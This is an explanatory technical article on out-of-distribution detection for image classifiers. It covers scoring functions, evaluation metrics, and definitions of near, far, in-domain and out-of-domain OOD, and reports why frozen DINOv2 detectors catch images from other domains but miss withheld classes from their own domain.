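# Near-OOD and far-OOD detection: why a foundation model can succeed at one and fail at the other

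## What an out-of-distribution detector measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that a deployed machine-learning model was not trained to handle. Most work on the subject concerns image classifiers. A classifier always picks one of the classes it learned, even when none of them is right, and its answer may look confident. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or another system can deal with them.

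Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, used a dataset of colon tissue microscope images with nine tissue types, training on six and withholding three. For a classifier trained this way, new images of the six known types are in-distribution (ID). A patch of a withheld tissue type and a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection are both OOD, because neither belongs to a known class. The digit comes from a different domain, whereas the withheld tissue shares its microscope and general look with the training images. Large pretrained image models tend to catch the digit and miss the tissue, and a classifier trained on tissue alone can miss both. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing what a detector computes.

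### Features, scores and thresholds

A neural network processes an image in stages. The next-to-last stage produces a long vector called the features, z, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a common image network. The last stage combines the features into one number per class, called the logit fᵢ. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one. A detector can start from the features or from the logits.

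*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a widely used benchmark for these methods, defines a detector as a scoring function plus a threshold. The function gives each image a score for how foreign it looks, and the detector flags every image whose score reaches the threshold. Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means ID, but in the formulas below a high score means OOD.

The threshold is easy to set because doing so requires no OOD examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming et al., 2022) sets it so that about 95% of ID images pass. Moving the threshold trades missed OOD images against false alarms. If the unknown tissue and the known tissue have the same range of scores, no threshold will separate them.

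### Four scores

The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the class that the classifier picks:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The OOD score is then 1 − MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew when they proposed it that the probability alone is a poor guide to confidence, as their noise experiment shows. But they found that OOD images tend to have a lower MSP than correctly classified ID images, and a detector needs only that ordering.

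Softmax does throw something away. Add the same amount to every logit and the probabilities do not change. Suppose, with three classes for brevity, that a known tissue patch produces the logits 8, 2 and 1, and the digit 4, −2 and −3. Both get an MSP of 0.997, although every one of the digit's logits is lower by four. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The energy is −8.0 for the patch and −4.0 for the digit, and a higher energy is a stronger sign that an input is OOD. (The general formula also has a temperature parameter, which is 1 here.) *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave an ID photograph and a picture of a street number nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The paper shows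 that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. ID images tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so these differences partly cancel in MSP.

Energy is still a standard baseline, but it has a known flaw in that a classifier may give some classes larger logits regardless of the image. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy, to keep this bias out of the score.

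Distance scores go back one stage, to the features. For the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one, store the vectors of the ID training images, and measure how far the new image lies from its k-th nearest stored vector z₍ₖ₎:

r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 50, the value used for CIFAR-10, one unusual training image cannot make a digit look familiar, because fifty stored images would have to lie close to the digit.

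The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored images with averages. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix S, which records how the features vary around their class means. The score is the scaled squared distance to the closest class:

M(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

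The factor S⁻¹ divides the squared distance from the mean in each direction by the variance in that direction. If ID images have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, an image two units from the mean scores 4/4 = 1 if it lies along the first and 4/0.25 = 16 if it lies along the second. The second score is higher because ID images rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction. Practitioners often add a small constant to the variances so that directions in which ID images barely vary do not dominate the score. Adding 0.25 would reduce the 16 to 8.

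The scores differ in whether they need class labels. MSP and energy need them indirectly, because they need a classifier. The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues needs them to group the images for averaging, but *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) builds a Mahalanobis detector from unlabelled ID data only. In its simplest form, the detector measures an image's distance from the centre of all the ID images.

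| Score | Computed from | Class labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − MSP | logits | yes, for the classifier |
| Energy | logits | yes, for the classifier |
| kNN distance | features and stored ID images | no |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | features, class means, covariance | yes, for the means |
| Mahalanobis, one overall mean | features, one mean, covariance | no |

A "no" in the table means only that the score's formula doesn't use labels. The network that produces the features may well have been trained on labels, in which case the kNN score depends on them indirectly.

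None of the four scores directly measures whether an image belongs to a known class, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A distance score measures how far the features lie from those of the training images. A logit-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and the classifier can be unsure about an ordinary but ambiguous ID image. Li, Lu and colleagues regard this mismatch as fundamental for classifiers trained only on ID classes, with no easy fix. Even if that claim is too strong, a score works only where unfamiliar classes happen to produce unusual features or logits.

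### Where the features come from

A distance score can use features from any network, so it matters how the network learned them. In supervised learning, people label the training images and the network learns to predict the labels. Self-supervised learning uses no labels and instead trains the network on a task made from the images themselves, which *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) calls a surrogate task. One such task is to predict how far an image has been rotated. Another, SimCLR, distorts each image in two random ways and trains the network to give both versions similar features. Researchers use the task only to get the features that the network learns from it.

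Foundation models apply this idea, or something close to it, on a large scale. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes them as large networks, pretrained on massive and diverse data, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The two that matter most for OOD detection in images are DINOv2 and CLIP. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone, using self-supervision, while OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions. Captions are not class labels, but training on them lets a user compare a new image with the names of the ID classes and get something like logits without labelling any images.

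A hospital with colon images could use DINOv2 in several ways. It could keep the pretrained weights frozen, meaning unchanged, and compute a kNN or Mahalanobis score on the features. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Domain Feature Collapse*, using kNN with k = 50. The hospital could also train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen features. The probe needs labelled images and produces logits, which make it possible to compute MSP and energy scores without changing the features. Or the hospital could fine-tune the model by continuing to train its weights on the labelled colon images, which does change the features. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the model, reports that fine-tuning improves accuracy only modestly over a linear probe and calls it optional. That finding is about classification on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it doesn't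 show how fine-tuning on colon tissue affects a detector.

When a detector uses a frozen model, "in-distribution" refers to the set of images from which the detector's reference examples come, not to the model's pretraining data. A digit is therefore OOD for the hospital, although DINOv2 may well have seen digits during pretraining.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Researchers compare detectors by running them on a test set in which they know which images are ID. Suppose that ten images get these invented scores:

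| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID (known tissue) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| OOD (unknown tissue) | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 |

The ID image with the score of 8 might be a badly stained one.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. With five images of each kind, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. All five OOD images score higher than the four low-scoring ID images, which gives 20 correctly ordered pairs. Only the OOD images with scores of 9 and 10 score higher than the ID image with a score of 8, which adds two. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the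 Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, measures a detector's error at a single threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, and FPR@95 is the error rate on the other group. Papers differ on whether they set the threshold using in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs.

- **95% of ID accepted.** With only five ID images, 95% means all of them, so the threshold has to lie just above 8. The detector then accepts the OOD images with scores of 5, 6 and 7. FPR@95 is 3/5, or 60%.
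- **95% of OOD detected.** The threshold has to drop to 5 to catch all five OOD images. The detector then rejects one ID image, the one with the 8. FPR@95 is 1/5, or 20%.

So the same ten scores give 60% or 20%, depending on the convention. Neither convention is always stricter. If the ID images had scored 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 and the OOD images 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10, AUROC would still be 88%, but the first convention would give 20% and the second 60%. AUROC does not depend on the convention, because swapping the roles of the groups and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

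Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use the first convention and count the OOD images accepted. Lee and colleagues report its complement, the share of OOD images detected when 95% of ID images pass, so their 90.9% for one pair of datasets corresponds to an FPR@95 of 9.1%. Zhang and colleagues use the second convention in OpenOOD v1.5, treating OOD images as the positive class, so a false positive is a rejected ID image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* follows them and states this convention explicitly. *Domain Feature Collapse* uses OpenOOD's default detectors and refers to ID data rejected by its filter as false positives, which suggests that it also uses the second convention.

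Under both conventions a lower figure is better, and a useless score gets about 95%, because a threshold that accepts or flags 95% of one group does the same to about 95% of the other. An FPR@95 of 80% is poor, though better than chance. The figure also depends heavily on the OOD images in the test, so an average over test sets can hide large differences. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR@95 for the Mahalanobis score of 9.24% against street numbers and 83.50% against photographs of places. For kNN, the figures were 27.97% and 47.84%.

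Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD images are in practice. The threshold of 5 from the first set of scores catches every OOD image and rejects 20% of ID images. If one image in a hundred is OOD, the detector raises about twenty false alarms for each correct one.

### Entropy and mutual information

Several explanations of why detectors fail rest on information theory, and in particular on two of its quantities. Entropy, written H(x), measures how uncertain one is about x before seeing it:

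H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because its outcome is certain.

Mutual information, written I(x; y), is the amount by which knowing y reduces the uncertainty about x:

I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

where H(x|y) is the uncertainty that remains once y is known. Let x be the toss of a fair coin and y a friend's report of it. If the friend is always right, the report removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is one bit. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the report is worth 0.53. If the friend reports on some other coin, the mutual information is zero, and no clever way of reading the report will help.

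In the tissue example, the features z take the place of the report. Every score in the table is calculated from z or from logits that come from z. If z has zero mutual information with the tissue type, no score or threshold can distinguish a withheld type from a known one. Yang and colleagues base their argument against label-free detection on this fact. In a training set of only colon images, the domain never varies, so it has zero entropy and a classifier gains nothing by learning it.

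The reverse inference, from poor detection to missing information, is weaker. A detector may fail even when the features hold the information it needs, for instance because a distance score adds up hundreds of directions and only a few of them bear on the tissue type. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in *Domain Feature Collapse* that features may contain plenty of domain information while detection remains poor. We therefore cannot tell from a bad AUROC alone whether the information is absent or the score fails to use it.

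## What near, far, in-domain and out-of-domain mean

A withheld tissue type and a handwritten digit are both OOD for the colon classifier, but they differ from its training images in different ways. Researchers describe these differences with three pairs of terms: semantic and covariate shift, near-OOD and far-OOD, and in-domain and out-of-domain OOD. The pairs mean different things, though papers often use them interchangeably. A detector that does well on "near" images in one paper may therefore fail on in-domain images in another.

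### Changes of class and changes of style

A semantic shift changes which classes occur, while a covariate shift changes how the inputs look but not their classes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog. The blur is a covariate shift, but the image remains ID for any classifier with a dog class. They call a test that includes such images on the ID side "full-spectrum" detection, and they want a good detector to accept the blurry dog as ID. Both shifts can occur together, as when the tissue classifier is shown a digit, which has an unknown class and an unfamiliar style.

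For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish semantic shift from what they call background shift. They assume that the features of a text split into a semantic part φₛ, which depends on the label y, and an independent background part φ_b, which does not:

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), p(φₛ | y) ≠ p(φₛ)

For a classifier that separates praise from criticism in film reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features and "movie" is a background feature. Book reviews are a background shift for this classifier, because "book" replaces "movie" while the words of praise stay mostly the same. A request for meal vouchers is a semantic shift for a flight-booking assistant if none of the assistant's classes covers it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs often shift in both ways, and they classify each dataset by the more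 prominent shift.

The split predicts which detectors should work. Under these assumptions, the background cancels out of an ideal classifier's probabilities:

p(y | x) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y)

A score such as MSP, which uses only those probabilities, therefore cannot respond to a background shift. Arora and colleagues compared MSP with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model fine-tuned on ID text predicts the words of a new text. Perplexity responds to both semantic and background features. With film reviews as ID and Yelp reviews of businesses as OOD, perplexity had an AUROC of 98.7% and MSP 57.5%. With five known news categories and 36 unknown ones, MSP had 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs, and MSP did better on both semantic-shift pairs. Two pairs are not many, but a simulation with controlled shifts gave the same pattern. Real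 classifiers also respond to background shifts more than the formula implies. A larger classifier detected one much better, possibly because it had kept some background features.

These papers use the same terms but disagree about what counts as OOD. Arora and colleagues count the Yelp reviews as OOD, although the reviews express praise or criticism and so belong to known classes. Zhang and colleagues would count the same reviews as ID, and a detector that flagged them all would be raising false alarms. An AUROC of 98.7% is therefore a success under Arora and colleagues' definition but a failure under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues in both of their papers, defining OOD by the label alone.

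### How benchmarks assign "near" and "far"

Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how closely OOD data resembles the ID data. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang et al.) repeats the usual definitions, in which a near-OOD set has labels and a style similar to those of the ID set, and a far-OOD set differs in both. The standard near-OOD example uses CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with a hundred other classes, as the OOD set.

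OpenOOD v1.5 makes these assignments for its users:

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Basis for the grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | image content and meaning |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | how well detectors do on each set |

The near sets for CIFAR-10 show particular objects, such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR-10 does. The far sets contain digits, street numbers, surface patterns and scenery, which differ from CIFAR-10 in meaning and in low-level image statistics. Both near and far sets must contain only unknown classes, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

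ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, so diverse that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other images are close to them in meaning. They looked at how detectors performed and put the difficult sets in the near group. Those are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The paper therefore treats "near" and "hard" as equivalent. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to offer easy and hard tests, but it would be circular to argue, as is common, that poor results on these sets show that nearness makes detection hard, because the sets were labeled near on the basis of those results.

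### Measuring nearness

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) replaces this kind of judgement with distances in CLIP's feature space. It compares the ID set with each candidate OOD set in four ways. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features, and the Kernel Inception Distance compares the sets through the similarities between pairs of images. Neither uses class labels. A third measure takes the angle between the OOD features and the closest ID class average, and a fourth compares OOD images with written descriptions of the ID classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups.

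The results don't always match the conventional labels. SVHN, a dataset of street numbers, is far-OOD for CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD, but in these results it falls in the mid group for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. Nearness therefore depends on both the ID set and the OOD set.

Three versions of CLIP ranked the datasets similarly on three of the four distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth, the comparison with written descriptions, was unstable, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier never use it alone. Dividing the datasets into three groups worked best for their main ID sets, but the same rule gave two groups for ImageNet, which suggests that the number of groups is a matter of convenience.

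Two limits remain even if the ranking is stable. The clustering sorts datasets relative to one another, so adding a very remote dataset could move the boundary between near and mid. The distances also depend on which differences CLIP's features capture. If CLIP gives two tissue types almost the same features, the measure will place them close together even if a pathologist sees an obvious difference. When the detector under test also uses CLIP, it will tend to miss the same differences as the measure, so a link between nearness and difficulty would again come partly from the shared features.

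### In-domain and out-of-domain

A domain is what all ID inputs share regardless of class, such as the sensor, the style or the kind of subject. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues write it as a function f_d(x) that assigns a domain to every image. A dataset has a single domain if f_d(x) = d₁ for every image of an ID class. An image of an unknown class with f_d(x) = d₁ is in-domain OOD, and any image with another value is out-of-domain OOD. Unlike near and far, this is a yes-or-no distinction once f_d is chosen.

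Suppose a hospital builds a detector for chest X-rays and tests it on the standard OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The near sets contain photographs of apples and bottles, and the far sets contain digits and surface patterns. Neither group contains X-rays, so both are out-of-domain. The near sets were labeled "near" relative to CIFAR-10, so the label no longer applies when the ID set is chest X-rays. High scores on both groups would not show whether the detector can flag an unfamiliar lung disease. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues put CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the same out-of-domain group as the digits when they test detectors on tissue datasets, which are the closest to X-rays in their collection.

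For the colon classifier with six known tissue types, the terms apply as follows:

| Image | Known class? | Same domain? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patch of a known tissue type | yes | yes | ID |
| Known tissue type, unfamiliar scanner | yes | disputed | ID, with a covariate shift |
| Withheld tissue type | no | yes | in-domain OOD |
| Chest X-ray | no | no | out-of-domain OOD |
| Handwritten digit | no | no | out-of-domain OOD |

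### Domain features and class features

To explain how a detector can succeed on one kind of OOD input and fail on the other, Yang and colleagues divide the image itself. They treat an image x as a combination of domain features x_d and class features x_y. The domain features are the smallest set of features that suffices to determine the domain, and the class features are the smallest set that suffices to tell the classes apart. The definition also requires the two to be independent:

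I(x_d; x_y) = 0

For a colon slide, x_d would include the features that identify the image as stained colon tissue under a microscope, and x_y would include the cell shapes and patterns that distinguish tissue types. Images of a tissue type withheld from training share x_d with the training images but differ in x_y. An image of a digit differs in x_d, which is enough to reject it without examining any cells.

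The true label may depend on both parts, so Yang and colleagues write it as y = f_y(x_d, x_y). Their example is Barney, a purple cartoon dinosaur from children's television. A classifier that has only seen ordinary dinosaurs can learn to rely on shape alone, because nothing else helped it in training. It may then accept Barney as one of them.

This division resembles the one Arora and colleagues make for text between semantic and background features. x_y corresponds to their semantic features, but domain features are narrower than background features. Background features include everything unrelated to the label, even things that vary freely among ID inputs, such as the genre of a reviewed film or the orientation of a tissue patch. Rotating a patch therefore changes its background without moving it to another domain.

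Independence is a strong requirement, and whether it holds depends on the set of images. It holds trivially among colon images alone, because the domain never varies, but generally fails among all images. For example, if an image shows the digit 7, it isn't a tissue slide. The division into x_d and x_y therefore makes sense only relative to a particular ID set.

### The adjacent OOD benchmark

The standard near and far sets contain no in-domain OOD images for a specialised classifier, so researchers have to construct a test that does. Yang and colleagues do this in their adjacent OOD benchmark. They withhold a random 25% of the classes in a labelled dataset and train on the remaining 75%. They then test on a mix of new images of the known classes and images of the withheld ones. They repeat this with three random splits and average the results.

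Their datasets show how similar known and unknown classes can be. Stanford Cars has 196 classes at the level of make, model and year, such as the 2012 Tesla Model S, so treating a quarter of them as unknown gives 49 unknown classes and 147 known ones. In a dataset of faces labelled with seven expressions, the same face may appear with a known expression and with an unknown one. Two such images can match in everything but the expression, which is why Yang and colleagues regard adjacent OOD as the case where ID and OOD data overlap most.

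*Domain Feature Collapse* withholds a larger share of the classes (a third) and uses more repetitions (five random seeds), on 11 datasets that range from satellite images to yoga poses. On the satellite dataset EuroSat, a classifier might be trained on "Residential" and "Industrial" land and tested on "Forest" and "River" as unknown classes. The repetitions matter because the choice of withheld classes noticeably affects the scores. Five seeds cover at most five of the 84 ways to withhold three of nine tissue types.

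Yang and colleagues describe the task as new to OOD detection, although the news test of Arora and colleagues was already very similar. Arora and colleagues used one fixed split, with the five most frequent categories as ID, whereas the adjacent benchmark chooses categories at random. Random choice has the advantage of preventing a researcher from withholding only classes that are easy to spot.

Images from withheld classes come from the same dataset as the known images, but they don't necessarily look similar. Yang and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 contains classes as different as aeroplanes and dogs, and they expect less overlap among its classes than among cars or faces. An adjacent test on CIFAR-10 may therefore be easier than one on a specialised dataset, even though both withhold classes in the same way.

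### Why unknown classes cannot be ruled out

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang et al.) proves that a developer who collects a finite training set at random cannot be certain of covering every class. Suppose that inputs come from some distribution, that a function f gives each input a label, and that at least two labels occur. The probability that a new input has a label absent from the training set is then always greater than zero.

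The proof is by contradiction. If that probability were zero, every possible training set would contain every label. But any label with positive probability could come up on every draw, however many there are, which would leave a training set with only that label.

If, hypothetically, one tissue image in 10,000 showed a certain rare disease, a random training set of 10,000 images would have a 37% chance of containing no example of it. With 50,000 images, the chance would fall to about 0.7%. It would keep falling as the set grew but never reach zero. Yang and colleagues agree that more data can reduce this risk to an acceptable level if the sampling is random.

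Their main practical argument is that sampling is almost never random, because nobody can collect data from the future. A dataset of diseases assembled today can't include diseases that will first appear later, however many current cases it contains. They put the probability that such a dataset is incomplete at 100%. This assumes that new diseases will keep appearing, which is hard to dispute. Other class lists are closed. Yang and colleagues give the example of Second World War aircraft, since there will be no new models.

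The theorem's title refers to an unavoidable risk of overlapping OOD data, and the paper concludes that future diseases guarantee OOD data that significantly overlap the ID data, but the proof does not establish overlap. It concerns only labels, not features, so it shows that a finite sample can miss a class but not what that class looks like. A new disease might be nearly indistinguishable from a known one on a slide, or a student might spot it at once. Showing overlap requires the further premise that classes within a domain tend to look alike, which is plausible for tissue and for car models but much less so for aeroplanes and dogs.

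The features of a known and an unknown class can overlap when a network maps images from the two classes to nearly the same vector. The classes cannot share identical images, because the theorem treats the label as a function of the image, so each image has only one label.

### Four hard cases

Pathology systems sometimes receive chest X-rays because somebody mislabelled a file. Whether such an X-ray is in-domain depends on how the domain is defined. If the domain is stained tissue under a microscope, the X-ray is out-of-domain. Yang and colleagues treat it this way, though they also describe X-rays as a nearby domain. If the domain is medical images in general, the X-ray is in-domain OOD. X-rays can also be easier to detect than images that seem less like tissue slides. On one colon classifier, MSP had an FPR@95 of 3.3% against chest X-rays and 96.1% against textures.

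Images of a known class from a new sensor are harder to categorize. *Domain Feature Collapse* lists degraded satellite sensors and multispectral images from upgraded farm cameras as examples of out-of-domain inputs. Yet its definition implies that every image of a known class lies in the training domain, so a leaf with a known disease can't be out-of-domain just because it was photographed with a new camera. One could widen the domain to include both cameras, which makes the leaf ID. One could also let the label depend on the camera, as the form f_y(x_d, x_y) allows, and count the leaf as an unknown class, but a botanist would give it the same label with either camera.

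In practice, OpenOOD v1.5 separates ID from OOD by label, since Zhang and colleagues state that covariate-shifted images of known classes are ID. Its formal definition is broader. It calls a distribution OOD if nearly all of its probability lies on combinations of image and label that have practically no probability under the ID distribution. Taken literally, this would include pictures of known leaves from a sensor that never occurs in the ID data.

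Whether a warning would be useful is a separate question that depends on how accurate the classifier is on the new data. One film-review classifier that Arora and colleagues tested was right on 94.4% of Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8% of its own test set, so flagging the Yelp reviews would mostly discard correct answers. Another classifier, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% accuracy to 77.9% on sentences from other genres. Its users would have had good reason to want a warning, even though the classes had not changed.

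The marble countertop comes from a dataset of rocks and minerals with seven classes and more than 2,000 images. Most of the images show close-ups of rock or formations in the wild, but one labeled "marble" seems to show a kitchen with a marble counter. The picture is ID because of its label, although it looks like it belongs with photographs of kitchens. Yang and colleagues remark that the dataset appears to span several domains.

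Such images widen any estimate of where a domain ends. Yang and colleagues used a frozen DINOv2 to compute kNN distances for each dataset's training images, and took the distance that covers 99% of them as the boundary. It was about 0.47 for colon tissue, 1.08 for food and often 1.78 for rocks. The boundary for rocks is so wide that many unrelated images fall inside it. Yang and colleagues excluded the rock dataset from their summary averages as an outlier. That keeps the averages cleaner, but a hospital or a mining company cannot discard its data so easily, and real collections may well contain a few atypical images.

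The most general difficulty is that domains are nested. The training images for a classifier of cat breeds all belong to the domains of cats, mammals and animals. A photograph of a dog is out-of-domain if the domain is cats, but in-domain OOD if the domain is mammals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this hierarchy and add that wider domains have fewer domain features (x_d), since all animals have fewer properties in common than all cats do. Their extreme case is ImageNet, whose classes are so varied that they share almost no domain features.

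### Can the domain be fixed before the classes?

The formal condition on a domain requires only that all images of the ID classes have the same value of f_d, and many functions meet it. At one extreme, the domain could include all images, so no input would be out-of-domain. At the other, it could include only images of the ID classes, so every unknown class would be out-of-domain and there would be no in-domain OOD. Every useful choice lies between these extremes, but the formal condition doesn't determine which one to use.

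Some domain features can be specified before the classes. A hospital knows which microscope and stain it uses before it decides which tissue types to distinguish, and it can require every valid input to match them. But whether a property counts as a domain feature still depends on the classes. If the hospital wanted to sort incoming files into X-rays and tissue slides, the kind of image would be the class. Similarly, the features that mark an animal as a cat belong to x_d for a classifier of cat breeds, but to x_y for a classifier of cats and dogs.

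The classes also determine which inputs count as OOD. Yang and colleagues note that a system meant to detect any disease can treat a new disease as familiar without performing worse. A slide showing the new disease is ID if the class is "diseased", but in-domain OOD if the classes are a list of named diseases that doesn't include it.

The adjacent benchmark avoids the question by treating each dataset as a domain. The satellite domain, for example, is whatever EuroSat contains, and withheld EuroSat classes are in-domain OOD. This works well for colon tissue and less well for rocks. It also makes the domain depend on the list of classes that the dataset's makers chose before anyone withheld a third of them.

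## How frozen models score on new domains and on new classes

A detector built on a frozen foundation model can catch nearly every image from another domain and still miss most new classes from its own. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues measured both abilities with the same model, score and known images, so only the OOD images differed. The gap also appears with another distance score and in text, although its size varies a lot between datasets.

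### Frozen DINOv2 on eight specialised datasets

Each of the eight datasets covers one domain. Four each come from a single kind of sensor or source: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images of land use (EuroSAT) and small grey catalogue pictures of clothes (Fashion). The other four each contain photographs of one subject: food, rocks, yoga poses or garbage. As in the adjacent benchmark, Yang and colleagues withheld some classes of each dataset, here about a third, and repeated the test with five different splits. The out-of-domain images were the same for every dataset and included digits, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

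The model was ViT-S/14, the smallest version of DINOv2, which turns each image into 384 features. The researchers left its weights unchanged and used the Mahalanobis score with one average per known class, so class labels affected the averages but not the features.

Averaged over the eight datasets, FPR@95 was 1.09% and AUROC was 99.63% for out-of-domain images, compared with 81.21% and 62.31% for withheld classes. This paper sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images. At that threshold, about 11 of every 1,000 familiar images are false alarms when the OOD images come from other domains, and about 812 are when they come from withheld classes, compared with 950 if images were flagged at random.

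The two figures come from different thresholds, but a detector in use usually has only one. A hospital that chose the threshold with 11 false alarms would catch the digits but probably miss most new tissue types, because their scores overlap heavily with those of known tissue. If it lowered the threshold far enough to catch the new types, it would send about four in five ordinary patches to a pathologist.

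| Dataset | Classes known / withheld | Out-of-domain FPR@95 (%) | In-domain FPR@95 (%) | In-domain AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6 / 3 | 0.35 | 100.00 | 28.55 |
| Tissue (kidney) | 5 / 3 | under 0.1 | 88.83 | 59.87 |
| EuroSAT | 7 / 3 | 0.19 | 65.13 | 76.10 |
| Fashion | 7 / 3 | 0.95 | 63.26 | 78.47 |
| Food | 67 / 34 | 0.67 | 89.31 | 58.91 |
| Rock | 5 / 2 | 7.20 | 87.09 | 60.35 |
| Yoga | 4 / 2 | 1.70 | 80.40 | 62.76 |
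| Garbage | 6 / 3 | under 0.1 | 77.98 | 72.67 |

The rows average 1.4% and 81.5%, slightly above the published averages, but the difference is too small to matter here. Rocks account for most of the out-of-domain errors.

All eight datasets show the gap. The best in-domain result, for clothes, is still 633 false alarms per 1,000 familiar images. That rate varied by about 22 percentage points either way across the five splits, depending on which clothes the researchers withheld. For food, where each split withholds 34 classes, the spread was only about 1.4 points.

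Yang and colleagues suggest that clothes and land use are easier because their classes differ in ways that general features capture. Clothes have distinct silhouettes, and forest, city and water reflect light differently, but withheld foods and kidney tissues have nearly the same DINOv2 features as the known ones. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it does not work for colon tissue.

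### Colon tissue under two scores

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues had already tested the same frozen model with the kNN score on the eight datasets above, plus datasets of butterfly species, playing cards and leaf diseases. Excluding the rock dataset, FPR@95 averaged 0.9% for out-of-domain images and 79.7% for withheld classes, similar to the results with the Mahalanobis score.

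In-domain AUROC varied widely across the added datasets. It was 53.0% for butterflies and 52.8% for playing cards, hardly better than guessing, although the same detector scored 99.9% and 98.8% against images from other domains. Leaf diseases had the highest in-domain AUROC of all, at 81.4%.

Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to test whether the out-of-domain results are so good because DINOv2 saw similar photographs during pretraining. They assumed that it had seen neither X-rays nor colon slides. With colon tissue as the ID set, the detector could catch 95% of the X-rays while flagging only 0.1% of ID patches. DINOv2 therefore seems able to separate two kinds of medical image that were both new to it.

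On the eight datasets that the two papers share, the in-domain averages are close, at 81.5% for Mahalanobis and 79.3% for kNN. The results for colon tissue, however, are far apart:

| Score on frozen DINOv2 features | In-domain FPR@95 on Colon (%) | In-domain AUROC on Colon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 28.55 |
| kNN | 67.4 | 73.0 |

The score is probably the cause of the difference, rather than the choice of withheld tissue types. Both papers also report results for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on colon tissue, and most of these figures agree to within rounding, which suggests that the papers used the same splits. With MSP, for example, both give an in-domain FPR@95 of 59.1%.

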